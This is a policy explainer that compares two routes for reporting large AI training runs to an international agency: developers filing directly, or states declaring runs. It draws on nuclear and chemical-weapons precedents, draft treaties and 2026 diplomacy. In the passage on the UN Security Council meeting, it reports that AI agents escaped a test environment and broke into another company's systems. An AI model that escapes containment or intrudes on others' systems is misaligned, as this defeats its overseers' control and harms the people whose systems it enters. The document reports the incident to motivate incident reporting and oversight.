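# Reporting large AI training runs to an international body: direct filing by companies or declarations by states

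## What is reported, by whom, and where international talks stand

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes it. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. An international agreement on advanced AI would need a record of such runs, because governments that want to limit, test or track the technology first have to know who is training what, where, and on what scale.

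The developer, meaning the company or other body that decides on the run and controls the resulting model, could file that record with an international body itself. Alternatively, it could report to a government, which would declare the run to the international body and answer for the declaration under the treaty. Both could also happen in parallel. The question is open for AI. States have faced similar choices over nuclear material, toxic chemicals and greenhouse gases, and they have not always decided them the same way.

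### Training runs and their size

During training, a program feeds data (text, images, computer code) through a model, compares the model's output with the desired output, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOPs measures the run's size. Developers usually begin with a long stage on general data and then add later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. These later stages can also be large, so a reporting rule that covered only the first stage would leave out part of what makes a model capable.

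Regulators pay attention to the size of a training run because larger runs tend to produce more capable models. Researchers have found that a model's error falls in a fairly regular way as developers increase the model's size, the data and the computation together, a pattern known as scaling laws. Developers also know roughly how much computation a run will take before there is a model to test. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, often use a threshold in FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation) to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. If such a threshold were used for reporting, any run above it would have to be reported.

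Computation is a rough proxy for a model's ability. Belfield concedes that scaling laws are not an exact science and that developers can meet surprises during a run. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a threshold fixed in a treaty would let increasingly capable models pass under it over the years. The proxy's great practical advantage is that computation needs machines, buildings and electricity, all of which an outsider can count.

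The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Take 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose that they achieve 40% of that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then:

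50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Some of the four factors are easier to check than others. An inspector can count chips, and electricity use shows when a run starts and ends. The peak rate is on the manufacturer's data sheet, but it depends on the number format (the same chip performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic), so a report has to state the format. The share of the peak is the hardest to check, because the developer reads it from its own logs and everyone else can only estimate it. The run above comes to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% and 2.2 × 10^26 at 50%. If the reporting threshold were 1.5 × 10^26, whether the run had to be reported would depend on this share.

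A second estimate starts from the model and its training data instead of the machines. Training a language model of the standard type takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 10^12 parameters and 2.9 × 10^13 tokens of training text also needs about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An authority with both sets of figures can compare them. Belfield recommends a similar check on whether the length of the run, the FLOP, the amount of data and the expected capability are in proportion to one another. If they are not, the authority has grounds to ask further questions.

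### What a report could contain

A voluntary basis for such reports already exists. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training where appropriate, to be open about how they do it, and to share what they cannot publish with trusted actors, among them their home governments. Belfield works out what this might mean in the period before a run begins. With the developer's name and the number and type of chips added to Belfield's items, a report could contain:

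- the developer, and the owner of the computers if that is someone else;
- the location of each computing site, its total computing power and its main source of energy;
- the number and type of chips;
- the planned FLOP and the expected dates of beginning and end;
- a description of the training data, for example whether it includes biological sequences, and the precautions against deliberate corruption of the data;
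- the capability level that the developer expects, and whether the model may come near a risk threshold;
- the safety plan: how the developer will watch for unexpected abilities during the run, which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, and how much time and support they will get;
- the physical, personnel and computer security around the run.

Compiling this information should cost little compared with the run itself, and Belfield argues that a company about to spend so much will have it anyway. Confidentiality is a more serious objection than cost. Competitors could infer release dates, costs and performance from the planned dates and FLOP, and attackers could exploit security details. Belfield therefore proposes a public and a confidential version of the more sensitive items. For example, a company might state publicly that its security is sufficient, and tell its home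 government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. Sites may not stay secret for long anyway because, as Belfield points out, a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier training run, and satellite images often reveal its energy source.

Belfield names the public and trusted actors, such as home governments, as recipients. An international agency would be an additional recipient, and the voluntary commitments do not require anyone to send it anything.

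The timing of a report also matters. A notice filed before the run describes what is planned. Not long ago, Belfield writes, governments first learned of a powerful new model from a corporate blog post. Advance notice lets public testing institutes keep staff free for the weeks when the model will be ready, and lets security agencies help protect the site. It also leaves time for objections, if the treaty allows them. A report filed after the run gives the actual FLOP and dates, the test results and any incidents. It is useful partly because it can be compared with the notice, which would show, for example, if a company had announced eight weeks of outside testing but allowed only two.

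Notices can turn out wrong even when developers act in good faith, because developers extend runs that go well and abandon runs that do not. The cluster in the example performs about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day and would pass 10^26 on day 58. If the threshold were 10^26, a developer planning a 50-day run on it would not have to file a notice. If the developer then added ten days, the run would cross the threshold without anyone having been informed. A workable rule would need to require updates during the run or set the threshold for notices some way below the threshold for reports.

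### Three reporting chains

Here, "the agency" means the international body, existing or new, that receives the reports. The same information can reach it by three routes.

Under direct filing, the developer sends its report straight to the agency rather than through a government. The agency gets the developer's own figures and can question the people who produced them. However, something must oblige the developer to file, and treaties ordinarily place duties on states rather than companies.

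Under a system of state declarations, developers report to a national authority, a government office that checks their filings and prepares a declaration. The state then submits the declaration to the agency. National law requires developers to report. The state's duty to declare is to the other parties to the treaty, so the agency complains to the government if the figures are wrong.

Under dual reporting, the developer and the state each report the same training run, and the agency compares the two reports. The comparison is more useful if the state gathered its own evidence, for example by questioning the data centre's operator or checking the centre's electricity consumption, than if it just copied the developer's form and signed it.

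State declarations and dual reporting also require deciding which state must report, because a developer may be based in one country (the home state) and train on computers in another (the host state).

### International talks up to December 2026

No binding international registry of training runs exists. The closest thing to one is in the European Union, where the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission. Governments discussed AI extensively in the autumn of 2026, but they focused mostly on tests before a model's release and warnings after something has gone wrong.

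The proposal closest to an agency is a call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission, which the Dutch government published on 22 September. The signatories include German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the prime ministers of Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They want companies to submit models to mandatory testing before release, with outside experts assessing the risks, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

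The word "consider" is cautious, and the requests do not include a register of training runs. However, a body probably could not verify compliance without one, because it cannot check whether a developer has tested a model it does not know about. The call therefore points towards some form of reporting, without specifying whether companies would file directly or states would declare the runs.

Its larger weakness is that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so a registry limited to the signatories would contain few of the largest runs under any of the three chains. Those few would mainly be runs for which a developer happened to use computers on a signatory's territory.

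The next day, the UN Security Council met in New York at the invitation of France, which held the presidency. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The summer's events shaped the discussion. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to the developer OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

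The speakers therefore asked mainly for incident reporting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and common standards for measuring capabilities. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full traces of their agents' actions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an incident notification system, as well as evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models and check that others keep their commitments.

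Amodei's verification systems, in which states do the verifying, come closest to a record of training runs. Stanciuc reports that Bengio also called for the licensing of frontier AI. If licensing covered training and not only release, developers would have to apply before every large run, and the application would serve as notice of it. Incident reports cannot replace verification or licensing, because they are made only after something has happened and cover only what somebody noticed.

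The United States and China, both absent from the call of 22 September, have set up their own arrangement. China's commerce ministry announced that they held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House, which prefers the term "super intelligence", did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

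The channel runs between governments. If a developer's model caused a serious incident, the developer would presumably inform its own government, which would then warn the other one. A state declaration would also go through the developer's government, but that government would then report to an international agency. The channel is for reporting accidents rather than training runs.

The preparations for the November US-China talks did not suggest that they would cover training runs either. The Chinese state-media commentator 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, named three likely subjects after conversations with people close to the talks: a common grading of risks, the scope and deadlines of incident notification, and the participation of more countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent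 expected an exchange on how to test advanced models before release. A week later, the governments had still not disclosed who would staff the channel or how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and Trump called for cooperation, but that the account included no specific safety mechanism. It is unclear whether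 officials also held the separate round of dialogue planned for November. A commentary by Gilad Abiri of 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. Abiri argued that an incident channel helps only after an incident has happened, and that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

The two governments remain far apart on a wider framework. China wants the United Nations to play the central role, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), while Trump, in Shenzhen, restated his opposition to global regulation. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain holds the next G20 presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. It is not known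 whether the agreement would cover training runs. Burnham would have to win over the US government, which, Stan reports, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

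## The case for declarations by states

Governments are conducting the talks on AI and would sign any resulting treaty. Supporters of state declarations argue that the governments that sign should also supply the information the treaty depends on, because they will have made promises to one another and have the power to make companies cooperate.

### What a state can do that an agency cannot

Suppose an American developer failed to report a large run. China would have no agreement with the developer to invoke, but under the treaty it could demand an explanation from the US government, which could then demand one from the developer.

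Governments also have the means to find out what is happening on their territory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list several in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.) A government can require owners to report every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, check distributors' sales records, question the technicians who build data centres, and send the police if it suspects that someone is hiding chips. An international agency has no police, and its inspectors can enter a building only if the state that controls the territory lets them in.

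Finally, a signed declaration makes it much harder for a government to avoid blame for a developer's secret run. International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as that of its state, so without a declaration the government could say that it knew nothing about the run. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, any party can raise a concern with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the treaty's governing council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Such measures would hurt the whole country, which gives its government a reason to check a developer's figures before signing them.

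This incentive depends on the wording of the treaty. If a state is responsible for the accuracy of its declaration, a false declaration puts it in breach even when the developer deceived it. If the state only has to pass on in good faith what developers tell it, no one is accountable to the other parties when a developer lies.

### How nuclear and chemical declarations work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has relied on state declarations for half a century. Its safeguards system uses accounting and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material from its declared use to weapons. The IAEA's model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, requires each state to establish and maintain its own system to account for and control nuclear material. According to an IAEA description of the system, the negotiators wanted a national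 organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible.

The operator of a plant measures its material and keeps the records. The national authority collects and checks them, and the state sends the agency three kinds of report, which the IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* names as the inventory change report, the physical inventory listing and the material balance report. The state reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. The other two reports follow a physical stocktake, also within 30 days. The material balance is a simple sum:

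unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − stock found at the closing count

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and then counts 519.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. The cause may be measurement error, or someone may have taken the material. IAEA inspectors make their own measurements and compare them with the state's figures.

Checking a declaration against physical stock is harder for AI. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material that is still in place, but a finished computation leaves no stock to measure. They can count the chips afterwards, but not the operations the chips performed. A state's declaration of chips could therefore be about as reliable as its declaration of nuclear material, but its declaration of training runs would be less reliable.

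Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers an AI version of the inventory listing, in which developers or data centre operators would send a confidential list of their hardware to a central international authority. She rates its feasibility as low for now because the authority would need the power to compel companies. Supporters of state declarations would answer that national governments already have this power.

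The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same method to thousands of industrial plants, most of them private. Under Article VI, each party must ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are used only for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming and medicine, and must declare the relevant plants and activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Under Article VII, it must ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and back the ban with criminal penalties. It must also designate a national authority as the contact point for the organisation and the other parties.

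The US Congress implemented the convention through a 1998 act, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for regulating AI companies. Chemical companies above certain production thresholds file with the Department of Commerce. The State Department, as the national authority, submits the American declaration to The Hague.

The convention also has a timetable that would suit training runs. For many of the listed chemicals, a state party declares planned activities at least 60 days before the year begins and actual activities within 90 days of its end. If a company plans additional production during the year, the state has to declare it at least five days before production starts. A similar rule could cover a developer that decides to extend a run past the reporting threshold.

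However, a state cannot collect declarations from companies until it has a law that requires them to file, and legislatures can be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention bound the United States from April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementation act until October 1998. For a year and a half, the government owed the other parties information about its industry without a dedicated law for obtaining it.

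### A draft treaty with reports by states

A draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, from November 2025, includes detailed provisions for state declarations. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would receive the declarations. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would appoint the body's head and could veto the body's decisions.

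Article IV leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, requires a report and approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and bans runs above 10^24. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23. The article counts either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not get under a threshold by changing the number format.

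A permitted run above 10^22 FLOP would go through the following steps:

1. The state reports the run to the technical body before it starts. The duty covers the state's own runs and those of "any entity within its jurisdiction". How the state obtains the information from a developer is left to national law.
2. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff can examine code and data at the facility or through a secure channel, and the state has to log their access and protect the data against copying. If they do not get sufficient access, the technical body can refuse the run.
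3. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the facility, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must agree in writing before training begins, and either side can refuse or require changes.
4. During the run, the technical body can monitor the training, request saved copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. The developer may make small changes that the technical body has approved in advance, but these have to be reported too.

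A state that discovers a training run above the thresholds must halt and report it, and the run can resume only if the technical body approves.

These limits are extremely low by current standards. The run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example is 170 times the size at which the ban begins. Even training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. The report is therefore a permit application for small and medium runs, and today's largest runs would not appear in the record because they would be banned. A treaty meant only to track frontier training could use the same reporting chain without the ban or the approval requirement, and with much higher thresholds.

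The state also has less control over the information than the words "each Party shall report" suggest. It is responsible for the report, but foreign inspectors read the code on the developer's premises and do not have to rely on a ministry's summary. Another version of the treaty, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, keeps the state's duty to report but has a milder approval procedure, in which 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval unless the agency gives notice that it needs more time.

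Article V adds a register of hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must find all clusters on its territory with a capacity of more than 16 H100 chips, bring them into declared facilities, and submit a register listing the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips.

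The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore carry out a run that should have been reported, but would struggle to complete a forbidden one. But 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three days. A register updated every 90 days shows where forbidden runs could take place but would not detect the runs themselves, so the draft combines it with continuous monitoring of how the chips are used.

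The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. A government needs legal authority before it can search for privately owned chips and consolidate them, and the American law on chemical declarations took more than four times as long as the deadline allows. Scher and colleagues mention that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. That would give it a legal basis for moving small clusters, but owners could still challenge individual cases in court.

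Taiwan would complicate any system in which states declare training runs. It manufactures most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to its joining as one. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement for AI would need China's consent, since China would sit on the Executive Council.

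### Checking the regulator and not each run

An international body could also leave individual runs to national regulators and judge whether the regulators do their job. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The proposal follows the example of the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, which audit how states supervise their airlines and ships, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' measures against money laundering.

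In one version of the scheme, each state would license the development of models above a certain size (10^24 FLOP is the suggested example), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before building a model, a company would tell its national regulator about the training procedure, the data and the hardware. The regulator would need the technical ability to check that the project ran on that hardware. The international organisation would examine whether the state had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them.

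A country could in principle obtain its certificate without ever sending the organisation a list of training runs, although Trager and colleagues mention a register of chips and their owners as an option. Certification may be enough to raise standards, but it would need an additional duty to declare large runs if it were to supply an international record of them.

Trager and colleagues compare their scheme with one in which an international body deals directly with companies. They expect that such a body would learn technical secrets from the most advanced developers, such as algorithms and methods of preparing data, and that these secrets would spread to other countries. Under their scheme, national regulators would serve as a "firewall" between the companies and the international staff. Trager and colleagues also think a regulator close to the companies can react to violations faster than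 an IAEA-style body that refers them to the UN Security Council. States could also choose their own way of meeting the common standard, which would preserve more of their sovereignty.

Trager and colleagues allow the international organisation to deal directly with companies in one situation. Small or poor countries may not be able to afford a competent AI regulator, so the organisation could monitor firms at the request of their government, which would remain responsible for penalties. Other governments might trust the results more than those of a national regulator. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's work to lift inspection and said that a notice would be less credible if it said the owner had inspected the lift. This argument is in tension with the rest of the proposal, because in the countries with the leading developers the national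 regulator would inspect companies and the organisation would only assess the regulator.

Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. If a state had to put these bans into its own law to be certified, penalties would apply by default and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's oversight falls short of the international standard.

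In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime and use their trade policies to draw in others. The plan's success would depend largely on who these players were. A ban on imports from uncertified countries would put pressure on a small software exporter, but other countries would hesitate to exclude the United States or China because their markets are so large.

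Trager and colleagues cite, as evidence that the method works, a rise in the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The rise is substantial, but it is easier for countries to adopt rules against money laundering than to catch money launderers. They also cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite enormous growth in traffic. This is weaker evidence, since aircraft, radar and weather forecasts also improved.

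Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a larger role for the international body. Developers would notify their governments of planned frontier runs, submit risk assessments and later perhaps apply for approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems and check that states and companies kept to the common standards. For example, it could ask whether the developer of a newly released model had notified the relevant government and submitted its risk assessment. Remote monitoring of chips and inspections of the largest data centres might follow.

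Belfield says his proposed agency differs in degree from the organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues. Their organisation would monitor jurisdictions, while his agency would monitor projects, meaning firms and facilities such as computing clusters, and might carry out inspections itself. The developer's duty to notify still comes from national law in his scheme, and the agency checks the result.

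To make states participate, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties exports of nuclear material to IAEA safeguards. Chips offer some leverage because many steps in their production each depend on one to three companies, and because stockpiled chips soon become outdated. But Belfield considers an agency of American allies without China the more likely outcome. Such an agency would receive no declarations from China, which has the second-largest group of leading developers, and withholding chips would give China another reason to build its own.

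### When a government filters or delays

A government that reports on its own companies may leave things out to protect a developer on which its economy or armed forces depend, or it may take months to file the paperwork. If only states made declarations, the agency would see only what each government chose to send. This has happened with nuclear inspections, when Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until 1991 while the IAEA was inspecting the sites that Iraq had declared.

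Supporters reply that the agency tests what a state declares. IAEA guidance describes state declarations as the basis for its verification activities, which then go further. According to Krawec, the agency compares what the state provides with what inspectors collect and with other material, such as news reports, scientific articles and information from other states. A state that omits something has to keep it from appearing in the other two sources. After Iraq, the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021). In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states make an expanded declaration. The IAEA says the protocol is also meant to provide assurance about undeclared activities. It applies only in states that accept it.

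Scher and colleagues build similar checks into Article X of their draft. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to look for violations, and the technical body would have to share everything it received with both. A developer's employees could report a hidden run to the technical body without going through their government. Any confidentiality agreement that forbade this would be void, and other states would offer the employees asylum. If there were credible information about a suspicious site, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the state would have to grant access within 24 hours.

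The challenge inspection is the weakest of these safeguards. The Executive Council decides by consensus and initially has only two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. An AI treaty with American and Chinese vetoes would be strict towards every state except the two that matter most, unless their intelligence services found enough evidence to embarrass each other's governments.

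Delay is easier to handle if a run needs approval. Under Article IV, training cannot lawfully begin until the state has reported it and the inspectors have agreed. A slow ministry would leave tens of thousands of expensive chips idle, and the developer would press it to hurry. If the treaty only required a notice, the developer could start on schedule whether or not its government had forwarded the notice, and the agency would need a deadline and some penalty for missing it.

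Some late or faulty declarations also result from a lack of staff and expertise. Since 2004, the IAEA has offered states peer reviews of their nuclear accounting systems on request (IAEA 2021). Trager and colleagues' proposal to monitor firms on behalf of governments would serve the same purpose for AI. Neither would help with a government that wanted to conceal something, because such a government would not request the help.

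Supporters can also question whether direct filing would work against a government determined to hide a run. The government could forbid the developer to file, or tell it what to write, and a company with its staff and data centres in the country would find it hard to refuse. Direct filing would help more where a government was slow or selective in its own reporting but did not interfere with what its companies told the agency.

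## The case for developers filing directly

All the figures in a report on a training run come from the developer. Under state declarations, they pass through a ministry before reaching the agency. The argument for direct filing is that this extra step causes delays and errors, and gives a government the chance to change the figures.

### What the agency would gain

Whether a run has to be reported can depend on the share of peak speed that its chips achieved, a figure that comes from the developer's own logs. A ministry can copy this figure but would have to take its own measurements to improve it.

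The agency's follow-up questions would also be technical. It might ask whether the total includes the reinforcement learning that came after the main stage, or the computation that another model used to write training text. An engineer who worked on the run could answer in an hour, while a ministry would have to forward the question, wait for the answer and approve its wording. Similarly, Belfield says that a report naming the owner of a computing cluster shows which company is accountable, and thinks that company is best placed to answer further questions.

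Direct filing would also be manageable because few companies make very large runs. By mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from around a dozen developers. If twelve developers each made five reportable runs a year, the agency would receive 60 notices, or about one a week. A few dozen staff could read them all. The Chemical Weapons Convention's organisation needs national authorities to collect its data because the convention covers thousands of plants.

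This argument depends on a high threshold, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most set a low one. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty sets 10^23, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10^25, which the European Union's AI Act also uses. An executive order by US President Joe Biden, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports to the US government above 10^26. The table shows how long 1,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would take to reach each threshold.

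| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 42 minutes |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 3 days |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | 29 days |
| PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10^25 | 289 days |
| Biden's executive order | 10^26 | 8 years |

At a threshold of 10^21, university groups and small start-ups would have to file, and the agency would probably need national offices to deal with them. Direct filing suits the two highest thresholds much better.

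Having the developer file a single report for each run also avoids missing runs or counting them twice. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer splits a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP between a data centre in Texas, which performs 0.9 × 10^26, and one in Norway, which performs the rest. If each state counts only the computation on its own territory, both totals fall below the threshold and the run goes unreported. The run appears twice if each state declares all of it. Governments could prevent both errors by agreeing on rules and sharing data, but the developer knows the total from the start and can file it once, under one reference number.

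Direct notices could also arrive sooner. Under the IAEA's timetable for nuclear material, the agency may not learn of a change made on 1 March until 30 April. On that timetable, a 100-day training run that began on 1 March could be 60% complete before the international body heard of it. A developer could send an electronic notice on the day it decided to start the run, and another on the day it decided to extend it.

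Finally, if developers filed directly, no official could remove a site from the report or delay the report until after an election. A government could still press a developer to falsify the report, but it would have to involve the company's managers and some of its engineers, any of whom could tell the agency.

Direct filing gives the agency better-informed reports, but developers have their own reasons to misreport. A company that wants to avoid an inspection, or to surprise a competitor, could choose the lowest defensible estimate of its chips' performance, and nobody would check the figure before it reached the agency. The agency would therefore need auditors, access to the logs, or an independent source such as the data centre's electricity records.

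### Who wants an agency to deal with developers

No published draft of an AI treaty appears to make direct filing compulsory. Scher and colleagues' draft, the most detailed on this point, requires states to report. Support for direct filing has to be inferred from the views of companies and scholars who want an international body to inspect, audit or register developers' work. Most of them do not specify who would file the reports.

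The best-known statement of this case is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even human-level general AI. An international authority would oversee any "effort" above a threshold of capability or computation. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer could deploy a model. They thought that tracking computation and energy use could make the idea workable.

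An "effort" here is a development project, not a country, so the authority would have dealt with companies. But Altman and his colleagues did not say who would report the computation. They suggested that companies could first adopt some of the future agency's requirements voluntarily and that individual countries could then implement them. Under that second step, national law could have required companies to report to national regulators.

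In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Altman again called for a body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July he proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyse risks and give access to the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Companies would participate in their own right and could lose access if they broke the rules, which could include a requirement to file. Losing access would matter to a company that depended on other developers' models, but much less to OpenAI or Google, which build their own.

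OpenAI's most recent plan gives governments more control. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. The standards would come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, national industry bodies and the network of AI safety institutes, and each government would decide whether to make them law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. OpenAI said explicitly that the standards would not be licences or approval requirements. One of them would measure how much research AI systems carry out on their own inside a company. Only the company has the data for this, which is an argument for asking it directly, but OpenAI did not propose an international recipient. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI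 proposes new ways*, that the incident standards would cover both tests before release and real-world events.

Two days later, Altman told the Security Council that common standards would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). He also asked for secure governmental and private channels for sharing safety incidents (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Private channels would let developers share information about incidents, though not planned training runs, without going through a ministry. Altman added that governments accountable to their people must shape the most important decisions.

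Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. The verification systems he proposed would require information from developers, but a finished model can be tested without a record of the run that produced it. So neither executive asked that developers be required to file training runs with an international agency. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed any new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). An American developer that wanted a filing requirement would therefore have to argue against its own government.

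Among scholars, Scholefield and colleagues come closer to direct filing. They propose a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. The auditors would have to know about a run in time to pause it, so the proposal implies some kind of advance notice. But most existing institutes are government bodies, so a developer might in practice deal with its own government's institute, which would then inform the others.

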